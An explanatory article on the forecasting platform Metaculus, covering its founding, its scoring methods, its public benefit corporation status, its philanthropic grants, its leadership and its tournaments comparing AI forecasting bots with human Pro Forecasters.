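# Metaculus: how a forecasting website was founded, funded and made a public benefit corporation

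## Starting the site: the founders, their purpose and the forecasting method, 2015 to 2020

Metaculus is a forecasting platform, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. A user might give a 30% chance that a new vaccine wins approval by a certain date, or a 5% chance that a government falls. The site combines these estimates into one public forecast and scores each person once the outcome is clear. Users don't stake money, unlike traders in a prediction market, who buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens.

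The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched Metaculus in 2015. It is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names public benefits that the directors must weigh alongside the owners' financial interests. Its largest known funder is the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The site's early questions ranged across science and technology, but over time the company turned more toward AI and global catastrophic risks, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war.

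### The founders and the founding date

Aguirre is a theoretical physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who works on cosmology, gravity and the foundations of quantum mechanics. According to Silicon Flatirons' short biography *Anthony Aguirre*, in 2006 he co-founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research in fundamental physics, and in 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of powerful technologies.

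Laughlin, an astrophysicist at the same university, had experience working with volunteers. *Scientific prediction markets* (PAH, 2015) reports that in the early 2000s he helped run searches for planets around other stars with the American Association of Variable Star Observers. Some of those observers became coauthors of the resulting papers. Metaculus credits him with expertise in prediction on timescales from the milliseconds of high-frequency trading to the long-term stability of the solar system. Much less has been published about Wainwright, whom Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind* described as a former postdoc.

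The site was running by the end of 2015. PAH's announcement on December 30 linked to four astronomy questions, the highest-numbered of which was 38. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, gives November 2015 as the founding date, which is consistent with the announcement. Silicon Flatirons gives 2014, but that date probably refers to the idea rather than the website, since Aguirre told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he started Metaculus at the same time as the Future of Life Institute. Metaculus wrote in a much later post about rewriting its software that the site launched in 2016, which is too late because PAH was already using it in December 2015.

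### What the site was for

Aguirre complained about experts who won't give numbers. In *Predicting the Future (of Life)*, Aguirre (2016) imagined a scientist who asks an expert how likely global warming is to run away and turn Earth into another Venus. The expert replies that it isn't very likely. Asked to choose between 0.0001%, 1% and 10%, the expert gives the same reply. Nobody can use that answer to decide how much to spend on the danger, or to rank it against accidental nuclear war or an engineered virus. In an interview with Ronson, in *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming*, Aguirre said that if AI is a tenth as likely as climate change to cause a catastrophe, it should get something like a tenth of the money.

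Small probabilities are hard to judge directly, so Aguirre proposed breaking them up. His example was a path to nuclear war that begins with ethnic Russians holding large protests in Estonia within five years. NATO then sends more forces, ten or more demonstrators die, and the violence grows into a military conflict. Suppose the protests have a 10% chance of happening, and the later steps have chances of 50%, 20% and 5%, each given that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000. This is only one path, and it stops at a conventional conflict. Enough such chains would form a rough map of possible futures, which Aguirre thought much better than no map. The name Metaculus comes from the Mentaculus, a probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

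Drawing the map would require a large crowd, a way to identify the good forecasters among them, and software to combine and correct their estimates. Aguirre had reason to think it could work. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had funded a forecasting program that included political scientist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. Aguirre concluded from its results that forecasting is a skill that people can learn and retain, and that pooled estimates can be reliable even on complicated geopolitical events.

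Laughlin's writing about the site is lighter in tone and more about curiosity than catastrophe. His blog post *Metaculus* pointed readers to a series of questions on the terms of the Drake equation, a formula for the number of civilizations in the galaxy that we might detect. The early questions were also more about curiosity. *Top rated questions on the new prediction website metaculus*, a user's list of the most popular ones from April 2016, included whether 2016 would be the warmest year on record, whether the Large Hadron Collider had found a new particle and whether an AI could pass for human over 20 questions. These subjects were much less grave than nuclear war, but the questions would resolve soon. Aguirre argued to Ronson that policy makers would trust a forecast of 90% only after seeing that events given 90% had happened nine times out of ten, and building such a record takes many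 questions with known answers.

Aguirre told Filan that he meant Metaculus to serve the Future of Life Institute as well as other planners, because anyone who hopes to steer the future has to know what might happen and how different choices might change it. The institute published his 2016 essay and interviewed him on its podcast in Conn (2017), *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch*. Aguirre is the only person these accounts place in both organizations, and none of them mentions money passing between the two. Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (2017) described the team as affiliated with Aguirre's other institute, which is for physics. Aguirre also told Filan that Metaculus had been of "surprisingly little" use to the Future of Life Institute.

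### One question from start to finish

Any user can propose a question, but moderators choose which ones to publish and edit them first. An early example, *By July 1, 2016 will a 'biohacker' create a new life form*, also covers whether the organism would enter the ecosystem. The writer of such a question has to define who counts as a biohacker, how different an organism must be to count as new, and what evidence would show that it had escaped into the wild. The terms are clear enough if readers would agree, both before and after the event, on whether the outcome meets them.

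Few proposals pass that test at first. Aguirre wrote in the comments at Slate Star Codex that most suggestions were vague or ambiguous. Even careful wording could fail. One question asked in one place whether the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock on which atomic scientists show how close they think the world is to disaster, would advance, and in another whether it would advance to two minutes to midnight. The scientists then moved it forward by half a minute, which they had never done before, and it stopped short of two minutes, so the two versions of the question had different answers.

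Once a question opens, users set a slider between 0 and 100% and can change their estimate until the question closes. They can also read background material and argue in the comments. In 2017 users could see the crowd's estimate before making their own, and Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, complained that he had to cover the screen with his hand to avoid seeing it. Early estimates could pull later ones toward them, so that a hundred forecasts would contain much less information than a hundred independent ones. Aguirre replied that the team was thinking of hiding the crowd's estimate at first, and Metaculus now does so for a period after each question opens.

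Metaculus calls its combined forecast the Community Prediction. In 2017 Aguirre told Conn it was just the median, the estimate with half the crowd above it and half below. One extreme estimate barely moves a median. Metaculus now gives recent estimates more weight. It keeps only each person's latest estimate, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives number *n* a weight proportional to e^√n. With 98 forecasters, the newest ten estimates would carry a little over two-fifths of the total weight, so the forecast can respond to news without swinging each time a new forecaster joins.

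Ninety-eight people forecast on the biohacker question, and the Community Prediction stood at 11%. The site's administrators then resolved it as No. Resolution is the decision on how a question turned out under the criteria written in advance, and only administrators can make it. They can choose Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, and since April 2023 they have been able to annul a question whose wording or assumptions proved faulty. Nobody receives a score on an ambiguous or annulled question.

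### Scoring the forecasts

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether 11% was a good estimate, because an event with an 11% chance should happen about one time in nine. Forecasters therefore look at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If someone gives each of 100 events a 90% chance, about 90 should happen. A person who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information. Aguirre also wanted precision, by which he meant probabilities close to 0 or 100% where the evidence allows.

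The Brier score takes account of both. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 on an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. The crowd's 11% on the biohacker question scores 0.012, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The crowd did far worse than that on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. According to Science News, the crowd put the chance of a vote to leave at 32%, so its Brier score was 0.46.

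Metaculus bases its own scores on the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Its *Scores FAQ* describes the peer score as 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithm and those of the others on the same question. If Alex gives an event a probability of 0.8, Bailey gives it 0.6 and it happens, Alex's peer score is 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 28.8, and Bailey's is −28.8. If a third person, Cedar, had given it 0.2, Alex's score would rise to about 84. A positive score means that a forecaster did better than the others on average, and the scores on any question add up to zero.

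These figures are for a single moment. The site averages them over the whole time a question is open, counting zero for any period when a person had no forecast, so someone who waits until the answer is nearly obvious gains little. Because of this averaging, the Community Prediction's published peer score of 21.9 on the biohacker question can't be calculated from the final 11%.

The logarithm also removes the incentive to exaggerate. Metaculus illustrates this with its baseline score, which uses the same logarithm but compares a forecast with a flat 50%. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance and enters 80% gets +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't, an average of +28. Entering 90% would score +85 or −232, lowering the average to about +21.

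In the early years, forecasters earned points under a logarithmic formula that combined a reward for beating chance with one for beating other users. Metaculus replaced this formula with the baseline and peer scores in November 2023.

### Why points and not money

American law was one reason to avoid real-money betting. Aguirre, posting on the EA Forum as aaguirre, wrote that the main obstacles to prediction markets in the United States were the rules on online gambling and unregulated securities trading. He added that Metaculus doesn't tie up assets. This matters most for the distant questions he cared about, because a trader who bets on an event in 2040 may have to leave the money there until then.

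Using points also reduced the harm from flawed questions. A Slate Star Codex commenter who had ranked near the top of SciCast, a market for forecasts about science, recalled a question on how far a ball would travel when someone in a robotic exoskeleton kicked it at the opening of the 2014 World Cup. A child grabbed the ball before it stopped. If a market cancels such a question, traders who have already sold out at a profit can lose that profit. Metaculus administrators can call the question ambiguous without causing anyone a loss. Aguirre also pointed out in that discussion that a market always displays a price, whereas a points site's operators can hide the crowd's forecast or combine the estimates in a different way.

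The method's weakness is motivation. Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted prediction markets, doubted in the same thread that many people want to make forecasts just to have them scored. He thought organizations should pay for the answers they needed. Aguirre conceded a related problem, writing that the site had a cooperative tone but its scoring gave people a reason to keep useful information to themselves. Years later, he still described Metaculus to Greenberg (2025), in *AI*, as a cooperative and slightly competitive way of forecasting, closer to science than to a market.

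### The Metaculus Prediction

In June 2017 the team began using forecasters' track records in a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction. It gave more weight to people who had done well before and corrected for overconfidence. Aguirre told Conn that events users called 95% likely were happening only about 80% of the time, and that with enough data the software could adjust for the difference. Science News had reported a year earlier that events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time, so the overconfidence seems to have been mostly in near-certain forecasts.

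At first users could see this better forecast only after a question had closed. Aguirre explained that if they had seen it earlier, everyone might have copied it, and it would have lost the independent opinions it depended on. Metaculus retired it in November 2024 and now keeps it only as a record in a tool for comparing ways of combining forecasts. On questions that resolved in 2021, it was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108.

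### Growth on a small budget

About 1,300 people had registered by July 2016. Far fewer probably took part in any one question, since the biohacker question had 98 forecasters. By the time Laughlin wrote his blog post, the site had more than 10,000 users, nearly 7,000 questions and roughly half a million predictions.

In August 2017 Aguirre told Alexander that everyone involved was very short of time and that Metaculus ran on a "shoestring," perhaps a fiftieth of the IARPA money Tetlock had spent. Moderators had to fix vague proposals by hand, and Aguirre expected that a larger site would need more people the team could trust to do this. The team still planned to build private questions, which users could resolve themselves, and a way for forecasters to work together that would reproduce some of the benefits of Tetlock's teams. Controlled experiments on when to show the crowd's estimate had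 to wait for more users and more questions. According to Laughlin's post, the company eventually hired a full-time chief executive, a chief technology officer, and a group of analysts and question writers.

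## Choosing a legal form and paying for the work: public benefit status and philanthropic grants

An organization's legal form affects who will fund the salaries of its full-time staff. A forecasting platform in the United States can be an ordinary company, a charity or a public benefit corporation. Metaculus became a public benefit corporation in 2022, a few months after winning its largest known grant.

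### What each legal form allows

| | Ordinary company | Charity | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can fund it | Investors, lenders and customers; foundations too, if the money serves a charitable purpose | Donors, who can usually deduct their gifts from taxable income; foundations and customers, but not investors, since a charity has no owners | The same funders as an ordinary company |
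| What directors owe | Care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders | Care and loyalty to the charity and its mission; they can't pay out profits | A balance between stockholders' financial interests, the public benefits in the charter and the interests of people the company materially affects |
| What it must report | Usually nothing to the public, if its shares don't trade on an exchange | Usually a public tax return each year, showing income, spending and top salaries | In Delaware, a statement to stockholders on its public benefits at least every two years |
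| Who can enforce the duties | Stockholders | Mainly the state attorney general and the tax authority | In Delaware, stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares |

Donors to a public benefit corporation get no charitable tax deduction, and an American private foundation has to monitor how it spends a grant, just as with an ordinary company. The main legal difference is in what directors may consider. For example, an investment firm might offer Metaculus a large fee to hide its most useful public forecasts from everyone else. Directors of an ordinary company already have considerable freedom to refuse, but those of a public benefit corporation could also cite a charter that requires them to weigh public access against the fee.

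Metaculus seems more likely to be incorporated in Delaware than in California, but its announcement that it had become a public benefit corporation doesn't name a state. Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's General Corporation Law use the name "public benefit corporation" for a for-profit company and require its charter to name at least one specific benefit, as Metaculus's does. California calls its for-profit version a "benefit corporation" and uses "public benefit corporation" for a kind of nonprofit. Metaculus's *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025) gives the company's name as Metaculus, Inc., and applies California law to disputes with users, but a company can choose California law for its user terms wherever it is incorporated.

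The state of incorporation matters most for reporting. Section 14630 of California's Corporations Code requires a benefit corporation to post an annual report on its website and assess itself against an outside standard. Delaware's section 366 requires none of this unless the company adds it to its charter or bylaws. Under Delaware's section 365, directors also owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. If Delaware law applies, a forecaster or public agency that thought Metaculus had abandoned its public purpose couldn't sue the directors for it.

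### The change in September 2022

Metaculus announced on September 12, 2022 that it had become a public benefit corporation. Gaia Dempsey, then its chief executive, wrote that the company already worked with nonprofits, foundations, public agencies and academic researchers as well as its own forecasters, and that it wanted a structure that better matched its values and actions. She called the change a formal acknowledgment of the company's aim to serve the public good. In the same post, Metaculus named four areas of focus and introduced a team for forecasting AI.

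The charter now commits Metaculus to three public benefits:

- helping the communities of forecasters and forecasting researchers to grow and learn;
- informing the decisions of organizations that serve the public good;
- increasing public access to information about forecasts of public interest.

Dempsey added that the team would report on these commitments annually. The commitments are broad and set no numerical targets, and Metaculus was arguably already meeting all of them by publishing forecasts, running a forum and sharing data with academics.

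Dempsey didn't say what legal form Metaculus had before. It was probably an ordinary corporation, since the post describes updating an existing charter, which is how an ordinary corporation becomes a public benefit corporation. The filing date is also unpublished, but the company must have filed by the time of the announcement. Dempsey wrote in a review of the year that the company made its three commitments shortly after securing a $5.5 million grant from Open Philanthropy in the summer, so it probably filed in the summer or at the start of September.

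Neither Metaculus nor the funder has published a condition requiring the change, though the order of events might suggest that the funder asked for it. Metaculus didn't need the new form to receive philanthropic money, because three grantmakers had supported it by then.

### The promised annual reports

Dempsey's review of 2022 is the clearest attempt to keep the promise. It mentions the charter commitments and gives facts relevant to each. Metaculus launched 13 tournaments that year with $77,500 in prizes, published 40 essays containing forecasts, and supplied forecasts for more than 800 articles on the site Improve the News. It also worked with academics on papers about COVID-19 and mpox. Dempsey didn't sort these results by commitment or compare them with targets, and the only income figure in the review is the Open Philanthropy grant.

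There appears to be no such review of 2023, although Metaculus published plenty of other news at the time. The EA Forum's log of posts about the company includes announcements that autumn of contests on space technology, influenza and new kinds of research organization. The next general review, Metaculus (2025), covers mid-2024 to early February 2025. It describes new tournaments, partners and software for regular users, but doesn't mention the charter. No review of the rest of 2025 seems to have followed.

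The public record therefore contains one report that refers to the commitments and one that covers some of the same topics without mentioning them. Metaculus may have sent other reports to its stockholders, which would satisfy Delaware law. But Dempsey made the promise in a public post thanking the forecasting community, and readers of that post would reasonably have expected to see the results.

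### Five awards from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy first supported Metaculus in July 2019, when it recommended $100,000 for work on forecasting the future of machine learning, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*. Good Ventures is a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The award was a contract rather than a grant, and Open Philanthropy noted that it didn't usually publish pages about contracts. Carl Shulman, an outside investigator, recommended the award under a rule that barred such investigators from proposing organizations they were affiliated with.

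| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| July 2019 | $100,000 | Forecasting the future of machine learning |
| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Improving the platform and Metaculus's services |
| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Improving the platform, for better forecasts on subjects such as AI and pandemics |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Continuing the same work on the platform |
| May 2024 | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing AI systems with people |
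| **Total** | **$11,882,400** | |

The 2022 award was 55 times the size of the first and makes up 46% of the total. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* dates the award to May, but Dempsey, posting as Gaia (2022), announced it publicly on July 28 in *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good*. Metaculus used the money to expand. By Dempsey's account, it doubled its headcount that year and built new leadership, AI forecasting, engineering and design teams, although some of the engineers didn't start until early 2023.

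Open Philanthropy was also a prospective user of the platform it was funding. It hoped the 2022 grant would give it, its grantees and many others better tools for planning against extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. For the 2023 grant, it again named AI and biosecurity as subjects on which it wanted more accurate forecasts. Both grants were for the general platform, so they could pay for software that served every kind of question.

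The last award was narrower: it was for a series of tournaments comparing people with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments* explains that the money came through a call for projects to test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. Open Philanthropy funded the award from its program on the risks of advanced AI, not its forecasting program.

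Three platform grants, all made within two years, account for about 95% of the total. The later two were each roughly half the size of the 2022 grant. The published descriptions don't specify how long each grant was supposed to last, so the smaller amounts don't necessarily mean that Metaculus's annual budget halved.

The total is also a minimum. In a post on August 25, 2025, Metaculus (2025) credited Open Philanthropy with funding a tournament on the budgets of the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation, but in November Open Philanthropy still listed only these five awards. The post doesn't include the amount, and the money could have come from an existing grant or from a contract that Open Philanthropy didn't list.

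Some money also supported Metaculus's work without going to the company. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* records a $121,124 contract in March 2021 with Hypermind, another forecasting company, to work with Metaculus on a tournament about AI development. The tournament covered subjects including computer hardware, research trends and economic effects. The contract went to Hypermind, so it shouldn't be counted in Metaculus's total.

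### Smaller grants and their limits

Before the $5.5 million award, Metaculus got much of its known philanthropic money from funds that pool donations from people interested in effective altruism. The Long-Term Future Fund made two small grants. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund then made two larger ones in 2021, of $234,543 and $73,500 (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, *May-August 2021*, 2021). The 2021 grants totaled $308,043 and supported six staff members, who together worked the equivalent of a little over three full-time jobs.

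The first grant was for about ten tournaments on subjects such as animal welfare, climate change and global poverty, as well as for better tools and an annual survey of Metaculus's impact. The second paid a question writer for a year and put $20,000 toward prizes. Michael Aird, who evaluated the application, was working with Metaculus on a tournament at the time, so he gathered information for the other fund managers but didn't vote. Dempsey's review of 2022 gives no results from the impact survey.

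Daniel and colleagues also wrote that, by default, the Infrastructure Fund wouldn't support an organization that already had money from Open Philanthropy and planned to ask for more, which made it harder for a growing organization to keep several funders. The managers didn't want to duplicate the work of Open Philanthropy, a larger grantmaker, or raise a grantee's total funding above what Open Philanthropy had chosen to give. They allowed exceptions and conceded that organizations with large budgets would ideally have several funders. The Infrastructure Fund was short of money and had just accepted $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, so even its grants would have been only partly independent of Open Philanthropy.

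Metaculus also lost the support of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, soon after receiving it. In October 2022 the fund supported a tournament based on the statistics site Our World in Data. Metaculus asked for predictions 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead and offered $20,000 in prizes, for accuracy on the two shortest periods and for good analysis on the others. It didn't say how large the grant was. The grant may have exceeded the prize pool, because Metaculus also credited the fund with supporting work by its Pro Forecasters, people with strong records whom it pays to forecast on selected questions. FTX went bankrupt the following month, and the Future Fund stopped making grants.

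### Income from customers

Metaculus also sells its services. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* describes direct forecasting work for organizations, which can include a tournament on a subject they choose. A sponsor can also use a contest to look for recruits, as the investment firm Bridgewater Associates did in early 2026. Contestants competed for $30,000 in prizes and had to let Metaculus share their names, email addresses and results with the firm. The rules refer to "customers" that have sponsorship or other arrangements with Metaculus to host competitions, but don't include the amount Bridgewater paid.

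Other clients want a small group of skilled forecasters. For the 2024–25 respiratory disease season, eight Pro Forecasters gave regular forecasts and detailed analysis to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which published their combined probabilities in its outlook. Pro Forecasters also wrote a report on research funding for the tournament about agency budgets. Metaculus noted there that Congress had rejected all of President Trump's first-term requests to cut the National Science Foundation's budget, but warned that the unusually wide gap between the House's $7 billion and the Senate's $9 billion made past cases a less reliable guide.

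In 2022 Metaculus developed private versions of the site for organizations of any size that don't want to reveal their questions. These private spaces fit the charter's commitment to informing decisions more than its commitment to public access, because outsiders can't see the forecasts. But the fees could help pay for the public site. In 2024 Metaculus rewrote its software and made the code open source, and about a dozen organizations have since made their own copies. An organization with its own engineers may now have less reason to pay for a private space, though some organizations have asked Metaculus about running the software on their own servers.

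Outsiders can't work out how much all this brings in, because Metaculus hasn't published its revenue and, as Topograph's *Business registers in California, United States* notes, California doesn't require private companies to file annual accounts. Prize totals are a poor substitute for revenue figures because the prizes go to forecasters. A partner named on a tournament may not have paid for it. For example, the Infrastructure Fund's grants paid for staff to run tournaments with other organizations.

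### The closing of the Forecasting Fund

Relying on one large funder is risky because its priorities can change even when it is satisfied with the work. By 2026 the forecasting program at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had become the Forecasting Fund, which supported platforms, research on methods, tournaments and efforts to get decision makers to use forecasts. The fund became inactive on March 30, 2026, but Coefficient Giving said it would continue to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

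The closing removed a source of money for forecasting in general. Metaculus can still apply elsewhere, but a fund concerned with AI may judge a proposal by what it does for AI safety. A commenter on the EA Forum made this point in reply to Marcus, a critic of forecasting grants, writing that other funds would presumably apply their usual criteria. A tournament on AI would probably do well under such criteria, but moderators or software that also serve questions about elections and space travel might be harder to justify. Marcus welcomed the closing but doubted that spending would fall much, and expected Coefficient Giving to award at least $5 million for forecasting in 2026 or 2027.

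Metaculus may have stopped receiving large platform grants well before the forecasting program closed. Its last listed award from the program was in April 2024, almost two years before the closing. The program was still making large grants after that. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"* includes $10.08 million in February 2025 for the Forecasting Research Institute, a separate organization that studies forecasting methods. Metaculus may have been spending earlier grants, earning more from customers or receiving money that neither side announced.

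No public evidence connects the closing to layoffs or reduced services at Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the Metaculus Cup, a regular forecasting tournament, grew from 539 human entrants in autumn 2025 to 1,130 in spring 2026. But entrants don't pay to take part, so a larger tournament can raise the company's costs without raising its income.

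## Choosing what to forecast: two chief executives and the move toward AI and catastrophic risk

Metaculus was already asking about AI and pandemics when it won its $5.5 million grant in 2022. Open Philanthropy had paid for a tournament on machine learning in 2019, and Metaculus later ran another AI tournament with $50,000 in prizes, equal to almost two-thirds of its tournament prizes for all of 2022.

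Gaia Dempsey became chief executive through her pandemic work. She joined as an adviser, then became what Metaculus called the "prime mover" on its pandemic project, and had been with the team for more than a year when she was appointed. The appointment was probably in 2021, since the project would have started after COVID-19 appeared and she was setting out a new mission for the company by May 2022.

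The founder who announced her appointment, and stayed on as board president, praised her experience, creativity and entrepreneurial spirit. The founders would remain closely involved. They expected Metaculus to move faster and in new directions, but didn't mention AI or nuclear war.

### Dempsey's four focus areas

In May 2022, Dempsey announced that Metaculus's mission was to build "epistemic infrastructure" for understanding, predicting and navigating the world's most important and complex challenges. The phrase roughly means shared tools for working out what is true and what is likely. Almost any question could fit that mission, so the company's direction is clearer from the four focus areas she chose: biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI. When Metaculus presented the list that September, Dempsey didn't explain how she had compared these subjects with others, but all four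 had come up in Aguirre's early arguments for the site.

Metaculus did its most varied work on biosecurity. It ran a $25,000 tournament with two policy groups, the Institute for Progress and Guarding Against Pandemics. It also worked with the University of Virginia and the state's health department on the Omicron wave of COVID-19, combining the crowd's forecasts with computer models of the disease. When clusters of mpox appeared in several countries in May 2022, there was little data to put into such models, so Metaculus asked its forecasters how far the virus would spread. Climate change got much less attention. Dempsey's review of the year mentions it only through forecasts of carbon dioxide emissions in a tournament on many subjects.

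The site continued to cover its older subjects. Its last tournament of 2022 was about space, and its journal published essays on icy moons and the theory of computation.

### Forecasting nuclear war

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed how Metaculus worked. Metaculus opened a tournament on the war within 48 hours, and Dempsey recruited more than 30 candidates for a team of Pro Forecasters. She also introduced a review for information hazards, true information that could help someone do harm. For example, a forecaster explaining how a nuclear crisis might start could reveal a weakness to an attacker. Metaculus can check a small paid team's work before publishing it, which is much harder with an open comment section. Dempsey didn't say what criteria the reviewers used or whether they had held anything back.

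The company's main nuclear project that year was Red Lines in Ukraine, which it developed with the nuclear security expert Peter Scoblic. A red line is an act that a government warns it will answer with force. Metaculus meant the project to give early warning if Russia became more likely to use a nuclear weapon, so a sharp rise in the forecasts would be a reason to reassess the danger. Pro Forecasters also forecast answers to key questions about escalation and explained their reasoning, and Metaculus compiled these into a report on nuclear risk.

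The written reasons matter here because the numbers are hard to check. If forecasters put the chance of a nuclear attack at 1% and no attack follows, estimates of 0.1% and 5% would fit the result almost as well. A reader can at least judge whether the argument behind the 1% makes sense.

Another project combined two of the focus areas. Metaculus worked with the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, to look for ways to lower the nuclear risk between the United States and China, especially as armed forces bring AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. The report drew on the views of nuclear and policy experts and of Pro Forecasters.

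### The AI team

In 2022 Dempsey made Lawrence Phillips, a senior machine learning engineer at the company, its AI Forecasting Lead. Metaculus had advertised the job as developing "a comprehensive AI forecasting agenda." Phillips was hiring two research analysts and an engineer that September, and Dempsey promised a detailed roadmap.

Metaculus doesn't seem to have published an account of what became of Phillips's team, which was supposed to forecast the development of AI. The company's next big AI program began in 2024 under a different chief executive and tested how well AI could forecast other topics.

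### Turan and the open-source site

Deger Turan took over from Dempsey in April 2024. Metaculus's later posts about its plans don't mention a continuing role for her.

Turan had spent years on ways to combine many people's opinions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling Superforecasting*, he told the podcast host Nathan Labenz about his work at Stanford on roughly two million public comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Many were copied form letters, and he wanted to know how an agency should weigh those against original letters and text written by bots. He later founded Cerebra Technologies, which forecast shifts in public opinion and consumer demand. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*, he was then president of the AI Objectives Institute, where he developed software to help officials hear from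 underserved communities.

He told Labenz that this work had left him with a problem. Even with a perfect record of what people want, a government would still need someone to predict the results of each option to know which one would achieve it.

Turan's first large decision was to publish the site's code. When he announced the plan in June, he argued that Metaculus needed the trust of forecasters and would get better software if outsiders could inspect and improve it (Turan, 2024). Staff had discussed the idea before he arrived but worried about security and about forecasters gaming the scores. Turan thought these risks were now acceptable because the new scoring system had been running for some time without trouble. He kept the option of selling closed products to businesses.

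A commenter from QURI, a group that makes open-source forecasting tools, welcomed the decision but expected the code to be too large and tangled for others to reuse. Other organizations copied it, and Metaculus (2025) reported that by early 2025 a third of its code contributors came from outside the company. That is better than the commenter feared, although copying code is much easier than running a working site with it.

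### Forecasts that someone could use

Turan told Labenz that forecasting research had focused on accuracy and paid too little attention to whether anyone could act on the results. He gave the example of a donor with $50 million to spend on microplastics, climate change or AI risk. The donor needs to know what would happen under each choice, which requires conditional forecasts, such as the level of pollution in 2035 if a certain law passes.

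Conditional forecasts can mislead, though. Suppose forecasters think war is more likely if a country receives new weapons. The weapons might provoke the war, or allies might send them only when they already expect one. In the second case, withholding them wouldn't prevent the war. Chevalier, who works at Metaculus, suggested asking about many long-term outcomes of one near-term decision, since other causes have less time to influence a decision made early. Metaculus tried this with the 2024 American presidential election. Its forecasters gave very different chances of Russian territorial gains in Ukraine depending on who won.

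Metaculus also began to publish indexes, which combine forecasts on several precise questions into one number. Its first was about how ready the world would be for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. "Will we be ready?" is too vague to resolve, so the index uses smaller questions with clear answers. Each question has a weight and a direction, which determines whether a higher forecast raises or lowers the total. The weights are a matter of judgment, but readers can see them and disagree with them.

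Under Turan, Metaculus worked with partners on a wide range of subjects. Besides its work on respiratory disease for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, it had projects with the charity evaluator GiveWell and with Kiko Llaneras, a journalist at the Spanish newspaper El País, who helped cover elections around the world. For Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy, forecasters answered questions that the group was also putting to 500 scholars. Bridgewater's 2025 contest attracted more than 17,000 people, over ten times as many as the year before. Little of this work was about catastrophe, and the focus on AI came mostly from a series of tournaments for bots.

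### How Metaculus compares bots with people

In these tournaments, a bot is a program that sends questions to one or more AI models, usually with recent news, and submits the resulting forecasts. Metaculus began the series in the third quarter of 2024 with philanthropic money, and in February 2026 made it part of a larger benchmark called FutureEval. The benchmark also has a leaderboard comparing major AI models, which all answer the site's questions using the same prompt. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports prizes of $175,000 a year for bot makers, most of it for a $50,000 tournament held every four months.

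In the spring 2026 tournament, described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. The subjects included Tesla's deliveries, the price of gasoline and whether OpenAI would file to go public. Ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, which Metaculus had picked mostly at random. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it together. Bots had only the last hour and a half of that period and couldn't see what the Pros had said.

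Metaculus then formed two teams, one of all ten Pros and one of the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions the Pros hadn't answered. If it had chosen bots by their scores on the shared questions, it would have picked some that were merely lucky on them, and the bot team would have looked better than it was. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' estimates.

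The head-to-head score on such a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the bot team's probability for what happened divided by the Pro team's. If the bots give an event 60%, the Pros give it 75% and it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. If it doesn't happen, the bots gave 40% to the actual outcome and the Pros 25%, so the score is about +47. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative average means the Pros did better.

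| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1, worked out from the p-value |

A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. Most of the improvement came between the second quarter of 2025 and early 2026, but without a comparison with the Pros in between, it is unclear whether the change was sudden.

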